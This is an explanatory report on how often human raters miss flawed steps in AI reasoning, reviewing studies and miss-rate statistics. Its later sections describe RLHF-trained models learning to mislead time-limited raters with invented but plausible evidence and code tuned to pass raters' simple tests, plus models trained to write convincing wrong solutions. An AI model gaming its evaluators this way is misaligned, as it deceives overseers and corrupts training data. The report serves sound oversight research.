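# How often human evaluators miss the flawed step in AI reasoning

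## What counts as missing a flawed step, and how is the rate calculated?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a hard question in a series of written steps, called a reasoning chain, before they give a result. The chain is sometimes how the model reached its answer and sometimes a defence of that answer, but either way one bad step can undermine whatever depends on it. An evaluator is any person who judges a model's output. A rater gives one verdict on the whole output, while an annotator labels its steps.

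Developers use these verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model until its outputs score highly with the reward model. The method depends on people judging well. In the OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe the limits of human evaluation as a fundamental limit on RLHF.

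*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training acts directly only on the score. When an evaluator approves a flawed chain, the reward model learns from it as an example of good work, and training makes similar chains more likely. Occasional random slips mostly add noise, but a regular blind spot is worse because the model can gain reward by making the errors that people overlook. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the end point as solutions that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed.

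Process supervision trains models on labels for individual steps rather than on final answers alone. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to mark each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were subtly misleading or valid but unpromising. They used labels only up to the first incorrect step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked for the first "major mistake", a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. They counted every earlier step as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. An annotator who overlooks a mistake in step 3 and marks step 6 instead therefore mislabels steps 3, 4 and 5 as correct in the training data.

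Labeling steps by hand is expensive, so developers have partly automated it. One method has a model continue the reasoning many times from a given step and scores the step by how many continuations reach the known answer. Automatic labels can be less reliable than human ones, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

### Four outcomes and two rates

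Suppose an evaluator must approve or reject each chain of reasoning, and researchers have a gold label for each one, which is the verdict they treat as true. Each judgement then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the evaluator approved the chain and whether the gold label marks it as flawed.

| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed chain** | Miss | Catch |
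| **Sound chain** | Correct approval | False alarm |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of flawed chains. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound chains. Since each rate uses only one row of the table, neither can be calculated from the other.

The original papers use the term "false positive" to mean different things. Wen and colleagues count an approval as a positive, so their false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, which is the miss rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers on psychology papers with planted errors and counted a reported error as a positive, so a false positive in that study is a false alarm. Lightman and colleagues use the term for a solution that reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning.

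Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, adopt that last usage. They calculate the rate by dividing the number of solutions with flawed reasoning but a correct final answer by the number of all solutions with a correct final answer. The rate is therefore the share of solutions passing an automatic answer check that contain flawed reasoning. It doesn't measure human error, since the human annotators' judgments serve as the gold label.

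### Judging the answer, noticing an error, finding the step

The studies also differ in what they ask the evaluator to do, and the difference matters. In an invented problem, a customer buys 8 pens at 3 euros each, gets 25% off, and pays with a 50-euro note. How much change is due?

| Step | Sound chain | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full price | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 × 3 = 24 |
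| 2. Discount | 25% of 24 = 6 | 25% of 24 = 8 | 25% of 24 = 8 |
| 3. Price paid | 24 − 6 = 18 | 24 − 8 = 16 | 24 − 8 = 18 |
| 4. Change | 50 − 18 = 32 | 50 − 16 = 34 | 50 − 18 = 32 |

An evaluator who solves the problem independently gets 32 and rejects chain A. This judges the answer correctly and counts as detection, because the evaluator knows the chain contains an error somewhere. Localization also requires naming the flawed step. If the evaluator guesses that the final subtraction went wrong, the response counts as a catch in a study that scores detection but as a failure in one that scores localization.

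Checking only the answer fails on chain B, because the answer is right even though the reasoning is flawed. An evaluator who does this approves the chain, which counts as a miss in a study of reasoning. A more careful evaluator who sees that 24 − 8 is not 18 and names step 3 has detected the flaw, but still gets the location wrong if the rule is to name the earliest error, which is in step 2.

The earliest-error rule exists because steps after the first error are hard to grade. Step 3 of chain A is a valid subtraction on a wrong number, and annotators could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct. For this reason, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of error-finding in mathematics, requires only the first wrong step or a statement that there is none.

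Chains like B are common in difficult mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had experts examine model solutions with correct final answers, and the share containing a wrong step ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on their hardest set. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases by how the model still reaches the right answer. For example, a model may compute x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value. It may also write down the correct number after a series of disconnected steps, without deriving it.

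Whether the −5 case counts as flawed depends on the instructions given to annotators. It counts under the definition Uesato and colleagues used, because the step states something incorrect. Wang and colleagues let their annotators disregard minor errors that left the final answer intact. Approving the same chain can therefore count as a miss in one study and a correct judgment in another.

Scoring evaluators on whether they locate the flawed step may still give credit to some who misunderstand the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI critic that correctly identified the flawed step in a counting problem but then changed the answer to 22 handshakes, when the true number was 12. People can presumably make the same kind of mistake. The user study in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) accordingly asked participants to find out why the error had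 happened, after they had judged and located it.

When an output contains several errors, the miss rate also depends on whether it counts outputs or individual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, distinguishes flagging a document as faulty from catching the individual errors in it. If a chain contains three errors and an evaluator has an independent 30% chance of noticing each, the evaluator misses 70% of the errors on average but flags the chain about 66% of the time.

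### From a miss rate to the share of approved chains that are flawed

A developer who trains on approved chains wants to know what share of them are flawed, but can't calculate this from the miss rate alone. In a hypothetical batch of 100 chains, 40 are flawed, and the evaluator has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The evaluator approves 12 of the 40 flawed chains and 54 of the 60 sound ones, so 12 of the 66 approved chains, or 18%, are flawed.

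Now keep the evaluator and change the batch.

| Flawed chains per 100 | Flawed, approved | Sound, approved | All approved | Flawed share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 81 | 84 | 4% |
| 40 | 12 | 54 | 66 | 18% |
| 80 | 24 | 18 | 42 | 57% |

In general, if p is the share of flawed chains, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the flawed share of the approved chains is pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)). An evaluator who misses three flawed chains in ten can leave a training set with almost no flawed chains or one made up mostly of them, depending on how often the model's reasoning was flawed. The share of rejections that are mistakes also depends on p. In the first row, the evaluator rejects 7 flawed chains and 9 sound ones, so more than half of the rejections are mistakes.

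There is some reason to doubt the table's assumption that an evaluator is equally watchful whatever the mix. The evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a weapon in a baggage scan or a tumour in a medical image. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from distractors showed no reliable change. In such experiments, rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40%, while false alarms usually fall.

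Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may point to publication bias. Reading a proof also differs from scanning an X-ray. Still, a miss rate measured when half the chains are flawed may not hold when only one in twenty is. If the miss rate in the first row of the table doubled to 60%, with false alarms unchanged, the flawed share of approved chains would rise from about 4% to 7%.

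### Chance levels and strictness

An evaluator who flips a coin for each chain misses half of the flawed ones and raises a false alarm on half of the sound ones, so 50% is the natural baseline for a choice between approving and rejecting. But an evaluator can get other miss rates without reading the chains. Rejecting every chain gives a miss rate of zero, and rejecting 70% of them at random gives a miss rate of 30%, the same as for the evaluator in the example above. Only the false-alarm rates differ, at 70% for random rejection and 10% for the evaluator in the example.

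Signal detection theory, the standard treatment of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates an evaluator's sensitivity (how well they tell flawed reasoning from sound) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a flaw). The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. An evaluator who rejects at random scores 0, however often they reject. The example evaluator scores about 1.8.

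A stricter evaluator with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 30% also scores about 1.8. On this measure, the two evaluators distinguish flawed steps from sound ones equally well, but the stricter one is more willing to reject steps. If a paper reported only their miss rates, the stricter one would look three times as good.

Some researchers combine both rows of the table into one score. Zheng and colleagues use the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed chains and accuracy on sound ones, which they call F1, so an evaluator who rejects everything gets zero. Wang and colleagues also report an F1, but theirs combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws that are reported, and it changes with the proportion of flawed chains. For detection in the batch with 40 flawed chains, the example evaluator would score 79% by the first formula and 76% by the second.

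Chance levels also depend on the response format. An evaluator who must name the earliest error in an eight-step chain or declare the chain sound has nine options, so a uniform random guess is right 11% of the time. Guessing an early step would do better in *ProcessBench*, where a large proportion of errors come near the start.

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to rate their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and counted only ratings above 50% as approval. An evaluator who picked a rating at random would approve 40% of wrong outputs, compared with 50% for a random yes-or-no choice. An evaluator who always answered 50% would be counted as missing no errors, although the payment scheme discouraged that answer.

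### Where the errors and the gold labels come from

Researchers can count a miss only if they know the reasoning contains an error. They can either plant errors or collect natural ones, which a model made without being prompted to. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), for example, reports a study that planted errors in some of the grade-school math solutions its participants reviewed.

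McAleese and colleagues used both planted and natural bugs in computer code. Contractors planted bugs by editing ChatGPT's code, and were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, more severe on average, and unlike typical model errors. The natural bugs came from tasks where an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem, so the set excluded bugs that nobody had noticed. A miss rate measured on the planted bugs is therefore likely to be too high for everyday work, while a rate measured on the natural bugs is likely to be too low.

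Planted errors are not necessarily harder to spot, however. Detection depends partly on the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), where experts reviewed an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, detection rose from 29% to 55% as the planted discrepancy grew from two points to four. A crude planted error may also be far easier to see than the errors a trained model makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises outputs to appear correct to human judges, so the remaining errors may be ones that reviewers struggle to identify. Simple planted errors, such as an altered digit, have not been selected in this way, so if the argument is right, they understate the miss rate for heavily trained models.

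The type of error could also matter. In Litvak's test, all seven planted errors that every AI system missed were deletions of information. It is unclear whether people share this weakness. A study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Gold labels introduce their own biases. The easiest to obtain comes from an automatic check of the final answer, which would label chain B as sound. An evaluator who rejected chain B for its faulty discount would then be recorded as raising a false alarm, while one who accepted it without reading the steps would be scored as correct.

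Expert labels avoid this problem but can exclude disputed cases. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, kept a solution only when three of at most five annotators gave the same answer, and discarded about 30% of the material. Miss rates measured on the remaining solutions probably make evaluators look better than they are. Other researchers report an agreement coefficient, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

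The experts also had reference solutions, which the researchers gave them after they hesitated over the harder problems. The annotators in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) saw the target answer too, with a warning that reasoning chains reaching it might still contain errors. An evaluator without such an answer has a harder task than the people who set the standard.

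Gold labellers also miss errors. In fewer than 1% of cases, the *ProcessBench* experts agreed that a solution had no error even though its final answer was wrong, and Zheng and colleagues discarded those cases. When the final answer is right, there is no wrong answer to reveal that the labellers missed a flawed step. If an evaluator later misses the same step, the study records a correct approval.

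## How often do people find one planted error in a short reasoning chain?

Finding an error is probably easiest when the problem is simple, the solution is short, and evaluators are asked directly whether anything is wrong. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues gave 125 undergraduates at two US universities this task for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They used word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, with solutions of four to seven steps. All the students had taken at least one math course beyond high school, so the arithmetic should have been easy for them. The students had no time limit and spent about a minute on each solution.

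Each participant judged ten solutions in one of four formats. One group read ordinary text. The other three groups used interactive formats, which also showed the problem and a summary of its quantities beside the solution. The first interactive format showed the text one step at a time, with each quantity in its own colour. The second showed the steps as lines of pseudo-code, and the third showed them as a diagram of linked boxes.

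| Format | Right verdicts | Implied miss rate | Faulty step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 18–29% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 10–22% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 8–19% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 5–16% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues use "error detection rate" to mean the share of all ten solutions that participants rightly judged correct or incorrect. They score separately whether participants located the error. Nine of each participant's ten solutions contained an error, so someone who marked every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups did.

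The score still limits what the miss rate can be. If m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the score equals 0.9(1 − m) + 0.1(1 − f). For plain text, m is 29% if nobody rejected the sound solution and 18% if everybody did. A whole group is very unlikely to have rejected every sound solution, so the true miss rate is probably near the top of that range. A false-alarm rate of 10% would give a miss rate of 28%. Students reading plain text seem to have missed about a quarter of the errors, or slightly more, even though they could have done the arithmetic themselves.

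The localization score is harder to interpret because participants named a step only after calling a solution incorrect, and the paper's definition leaves open whether the score includes flawed solutions that participants accepted as correct. Plain-text readers failed to find the faulty step in about a third of the flawed solutions if the score includes those cases, or about half if it excludes them.

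If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 31 people and 310 verdicts. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68–78% for plain text and 81–89% for the diagram. The real intervals are wider, because ten verdicts from one person are not independent. In pairwise tests, each interactive format beat plain text on verdicts and localization, but the interactive formats did not differ reliably from one another, and no difference in time was significant. The paper prints the same overall test statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, localization and time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three.

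The nine errors each person met were all of different types:

- a wrong calculation
- a wrong count
- a number misread from the problem
- a step that contradicts another
- a missing step
- an invented fact
- a faulty unit conversion
- a wrong operator
- a wrong formula

The formats did not differ significantly for any single type, although scores tended to be higher with the interactive formats on most types. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit of interactivity is general. But each person saw each type only once, which leaves about 31 verdicts per type and format, too few to detect a difference of ten or fifteen points. The result is consistent with either a general benefit or one confined to a few types.

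### Noticing that something is wrong without finding it

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 participants from university classes to compare six formats for a model's reasoning. The simplest was a direct answer with little or no working. Plain chain of thought is what models produce when told to think step by step. Self-consistency shows several independently sampled chains and takes a majority vote. Plan-and-Solve states a plan before carrying it out, Least-to-Most splits the problem into ordered sub-questions, and Buffer of Thoughts fills in an abstract template taken from earlier problems.

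The problems came from GSM8K, from a set of factual questions that require combining several passages, and from a set of logic and arithmetic puzzles. Chains averaged just under four steps. Lim and colleagues planted one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in each of 42 chains and checked them by hand. For the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some flawed and some sound. They could pick a step, answer "No error", or say that they couldn't determine where the error was. The self-consistency format required a response to each of three chains, so each participant made eight judgements. Of the 400 judgements in total, 173 concerned flawed chains.

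The published localization rates range from 52.2% to 95.5%. They exclude participants who did not pick a step, so someone who judged a flawed chain to be correct doesn't lower the rate. The table below includes those participants, with 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the paper's counts.

| Format | Published localization | Right step named, all flawed chains | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
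| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% (21/22) | 88% (21/24), interval 69–96% | 8% (2/26), interval 2–24% |
| Least-to-Most | 90.5% (19/21) | 73% (19/26), interval 54–86% | 21% (5/24), interval 9–40% |
| Self-consistency | 73.2% (30/41) | 65% (30/46), interval 51–77% | 13% (13/104), interval 7–20% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% (15/25) | 58% (15/26), interval 39–74% | 13% (3/24), interval 4–31% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 57.1% (12/21) | 50% (12/24), interval 31–69% | 19% (5/26), interval 9–38% |
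| Buffer of Thoughts | 52.2% (12/23) | 44% (12/27), interval 28–63% | 17% (4/23), interval 7–37% |

Even the published 95.5% has an interval of 78–99%. The false-alarm rates are even less certain, since the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is two cases against five. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The localization gap between plain chain of thought and Buffer of Thoughts is much less likely to be chance, but it is confounded by question type. Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, while the other four formats had flawed chains only in arithmetic and logic.

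Across all formats, participants identified the flawed step in 109 of the 173 flawed cases, or 63%. In 44 cases they noticed a problem but picked the wrong step, in 10 they said they couldn't determine the step, and in 10 they answered "No error". They therefore failed to detect the error in 6% of flawed cases, or 12% if "I cannot determine" also counts as a miss.

Participants may have done well partly because each saw the same problem eight times. If a planted error changes the final answer, that chain disagrees with the sound ones, and a participant could spot it without following its steps. People who picked a step in a flawed chain said in 148 of 153 cases that the error affected the answer. An evaluator who sees a single chain has no others to compare it with, so evaluators probably miss more than 6% of errors in ordinary use.

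Participants who found the flawed step did not always understand the mistake. Of the 109 times participants found the step, they described the type of error correctly only 43 times. For Plan-and-Solve, none of the 12 people who found the step described the error type correctly. Some of the incorrect descriptions may be due to the categories offered, since a false premise can also look like a missing step.

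### What the two experiments cover

The studies look alike, yet their headline figures measure different things.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 125 | 50 |
| Error-finding judgements per person | 10, each on a different problem | 8, all on one problem |
| Flawed share of chains | 90% | 43% |
| Steps per chain | 4 to 7 | about 4 |
| Headline score | Right verdicts on all chains | Right step, among people who picked one |
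| Flawed chains judged sound | 18–29% for plain text | 6% over all formats |

Both experiments suggest that people fail on a substantial share of flawed chains, even when they know an error may be there and the material is easy. They either approve the chain or blame the wrong step. Mistaken approvals are the main concern for a developer who wants a verdict on the whole output, but blaming the wrong step also matters when the developer is collecting labels for process supervision.

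Neither experiment tested hard problems or natural errors. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that the model answered correctly in all six formats, which favours easy problems. Every participant also knew that errors were possible, because the interface included a question about them every time. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues saw an error in nine out of ten solutions and may well have come to expect one. Results from chains of four to seven steps are also weak evidence about the much longer chains that current models produce.

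### When the reader agrees with the answer

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, removed one of these advantages by showing each of 800 crowd workers a single chain, so nobody could learn from earlier items how common errors were. The chain discussed a picture and a short description of a social situation, then concluded whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

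Park and colleagues started with reasoning chains that they had checked for errors. They deleted a necessary step from some, made one step contradict the rest in others, and added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text to others. Participants missed 61% of the omissions (interval 53–67%), 34% of the invented details and 31% of the contradictions. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains.

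Like people, the AI reviewers in Litvak's test had trouble spotting deleted steps. A deletion is harder to spot than a contradiction because it doesn't leave two sentences that a reader can compare. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to count as an error. Whether people miss omissions or choose not to count them matters in practice because omissions were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined chains that six AI models had written unaided.

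Half of the chains ended in the verdict that the benchmark's annotators had chosen and half in the opposite one, so the design also shows how often people find the error when the verdict looks right.

| Share of participants who reported an error | Verdict matches the benchmark | Verdict contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
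| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People missed far more errors when the verdict was expected. They missed 45% of contradictions in those cases, compared with 18% when the verdict was unexpected. But they also raised far fewer false alarms when the verdict was expected, and their sensitivity (d′) was no worse. For contradictions, d′ was about 1.9 with an expected verdict and 1.5 with an unexpected one. These figures are rough, with around 100 people in each cell, but they suggest that an unexpected verdict mostly made people more willing to report an error, whether or not there was one.

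This is still a problem for training, because flawed chains with right answers already pass automatic answer checks, and people are also least inclined to object to them. The effect may be larger for moral questions, since readers can't verify the answer as they can in arithmetic and tend to have opinions already.

### Presentation can change how readily people object

Better layouts don't always reduce misses. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting on errors that models had made on their own. Each of 63 students judged ten answers from a pool in which half were wrong, with at most two minutes per answer. One group saw the key facts highlighted in both the question and the reasoning, while the other saw the same text without highlights.

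Students missed 28% of the wrong answers with plain text and 45% with highlights. That 17-point difference could plausibly be as small as 4 points or as large as 31, judging by the spread between participants and assuming groups of equal size. The highlights also made students faster (47 seconds per answer instead of 62) and more willing to accept right answers (84% instead of 79%). Their sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong answers (d′) fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1, so much of the change seems to be a greater readiness to approve.

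Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise accuracy on realistic data, where most answers are right. By their own figures, this holds when fewer than about one in four answers is wrong. But readers with highlights also approve more of the wrong answers, which may matter more than overall accuracy to a developer trying to keep errors out of training data.

Zhou and colleagues, who took the idea for their colour coding from *HoT*, did find an improvement. Their interactive formats changed several things at once, including the layout and the problem summary, and one of those may have helped. But nine in ten solutions were flawed, so a format that only made people readier to object would also have raised the score. With a single sound solution per participant, the study can't separate that effect from a real improvement in distinguishing good reasoning from bad. The localization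 scores give some support to a real improvement, because a suspicious reader who hasn't found the error would struggle to name its step.

Park and colleagues also tested the effect of tone by rewriting their chains to sound hedged, neutral or confident, replacing words such as "might" with words such as "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50% of hedged chains, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. These figures appear to include sound chains, because the average for flawed chains alone would be about 58%. Confident wording evidently makes people report fewer errors, but it is less clear how much of the drop consists of real errors they would otherwise have caught. The researchers found the drop most pronounced for omissions. Self-reported trust stayed almost the same across the three tones, so a survey of trust alone would have shown no effect.

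### Preferred formats and measured performance

Lim and colleagues compared users' opinions of reasoning formats, which developers often rely on when choosing an interface, with how well users found errors. When asked which format was most helpful overall, 13 of the 50 participants chose Plan-and-Solve, while plain chain of thought and Least-to-Most were each chosen by 11. But people reading Plan-and-Solve identified the faulty step in only half of the flawed chains, compared with 88% for plain chain of thought. Participants also felt the least need to verify Plan-and-Solve before making a real decision, though the differences on that question were small.

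The evidence is mixed for the sharp split the paper reports between preference and performance. A lead of 13 votes to 11 is too small to show a preference. Plain chain of thought got the most votes, 16, for making wrong steps easy to detect, and it also had the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding. Least-to-Most got the most votes for making errors easy to locate and came second in measured localization. The case against Least-to-Most rests on five false alarms. Plan-and-Solve does show a mismatch between preference and performance, which suggests that a visible plan can make a solution look well organised without helping the reader find the wrong step.

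Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues liked the formats on which people did well. They rated the diagram highest for understanding and for spotting errors, and plain text lowest for engagement. But each participant had used only one format, so none of them had compared it with the others.

The evidence for some tools is little more than user ratings. *When the Chain Breaks* describes an interface that marks suspect steps in red, and its 16 test users gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. In a separate test against human labels, the detector behind the interface found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. Its designers accept the false alarms because they expect users to check every red mark. The ratings don't measure how often users judged those marks correctly, or how many errors they missed in unmarked steps.

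## How often do time-limited raters approve wrong answers, and does RLHF raise the rate?

The students in the previous section mostly judged short chains with errors researchers had planted. Raters who supply training data often face longer material, natural errors and a deadline. Wen and colleagues measured how often raters missed errors under those conditions, using outputs from the same model before and after RLHF.

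### Two tasks with a deadline

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The researchers kept two options per question, the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model picked one and wrote an argument for it. Three to five readers without a time limit had already determined which option was right.

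For the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to algorithmic puzzles from the APPS dataset. Each puzzle comes with an average of 34 unit tests, automatic checks that run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its puzzle's tests.

Wen and colleagues started with small open models, of about seven billion parameters each, that had been trained to imitate existing arguments or reference programs. They then trained these models further against an automatic reward. On the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write prompts and compare two models' replies.

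The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than the full test suite did (0.49).

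The raters were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The Upwork raters had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers. They dropped readers who were too often wrong, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and programmers who cheated or tested carelessly, so an unscreened group would probably miss more errors.

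Each task used 250 questions. On 200 of them, the initial and trained models were either both right or both wrong, in equal numbers, and on the other 50 only one was right. To correct for this selection, the researchers reweighted the verdicts when calculating approval (a confidence rating above 50%) and overall error. They calculated the miss rate only on questions both models got wrong, about 100 per setting. In the reading task, two wrong models must have picked the same option, so any difference in approval comes from their arguments.

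Raters did not know which model had produced an output and never saw the same question twice. When they judged a program with full confidence, they earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while answering "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea whether the program was correct would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, so the confidence ratings are a poor guide to what the raters believed.

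### Miss rates before and after training

| Setting | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Rise in points | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The abstract reports increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%", which are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved between 50% and 62% more wrong outputs after training than before.

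After training, both reading figures are worse than chance, and the arguments drew raters towards the wrong option. The programming figure is about the same as chance, even though the students could run the code.

The samples are small enough for chance to matter. Wen and colleagues report 150 hours of rating, enough for little more than one verdict per output. With about 100 verdicts per miss rate, the 95% interval is roughly 55–74% for the 65.1% rate and 61–78% for the 70.2% rate. The interval for the 18-point rise in programming is 5 to 32 points. These intervals treat verdicts as independent, but 10 students supplied all the programming verdicts, so the programming intervals may be too narrow.

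Even before RLHF, about two in five of the reading raters' verdicts were wrong, though they had only two options to choose from. The deadline is a likely reason. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. With three minutes, a rater can search for the relevant lines or rely on the model's argument, which may be wrong about what the passage contains. But Wen and colleagues never varied the deadline, so we can't tell from their data how many misses extra time would have prevented.

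Training also raised overall approval, by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely moved, so a developer who tracked only approval would have seen apparent progress in all three settings. If correctness stayed constant, the increase in approvals of wrong outputs equals half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in the evaluators' error rate. In programming that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or 14.35 points, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. By the same calculation, with the task-specific reading reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of right ones fell by 4.8.

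### Effort, individual raters and what misled them

To check whether a few gullible raters had produced the rise, the researchers compared each person's error rate on the two models. It went up for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is borderline, as one would expect with ten people, but the increase was clearly not due to just one or two raters.

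The programmers did not try less hard on the trained model's outputs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Effort is harder to compare on the reading task, because raters used the full three minutes for both models and could have tried less hard on the trained model's outputs without any difference in their times.

The raters' written explanations give some idea of what went wrong. Both reading models invented evidence, but the initial model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model produced plausible statistics and quotations. The initial model also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model defended one option throughout, and the logical gaps in its arguments were harder to see.

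In programming, the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one example, raters caught the initial model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. It made fewer of the mistakes raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

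This is close to what the researchers trained the model to do. They rewarded it for passing simple tests because raters write simple tests. The programming result therefore shows how far an evaluator's miss rate can rise when a model is trained to pass the same kind of check the evaluator relies on.

### When the reward is the right answer

If the flawed reward caused the rise in the miss rate, rewarding true correctness should remove most of it. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with that reward and had people judge outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, and the miss rate rose far less than it had under the flawed rewards. On programming questions, raters also became more confident and better calibrated.

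The miss rate on the reading task understates how often raters failed to find the error. The reward depended only on the option the model chose, so training did not reward good explanations. The model's unconvincing explanations led raters to answer "unsure", which lowered the miss rate.

Training a model to give correct answers can also make its work harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school math problems. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. At the start, contractors given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right from wrong. Their accuracy and speed fell noticeably as training went on, most of all on problems the model could not solve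 reliably.

That result is for overall accuracy, so the drop could come from raters approving more wrong answers, rejecting more correct ones, or both. The paper also defines correctness by the final answer, so some rejections of correct answers may have been fair objections to unreadable reasoning.

Kirchner and colleagues found a partial remedy. They also trained a much smaller model to recognise correct solutions, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that convinced the smaller one. Contractors judged the larger model's solutions about as accurately as they had before training, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone. The same method can also train a model to write convincing wrong solutions, and contractors caught fewer of those with each round of training. Kirchner and colleagues describe this last test as a pilot with design flaws.

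### The challenge to the training setup

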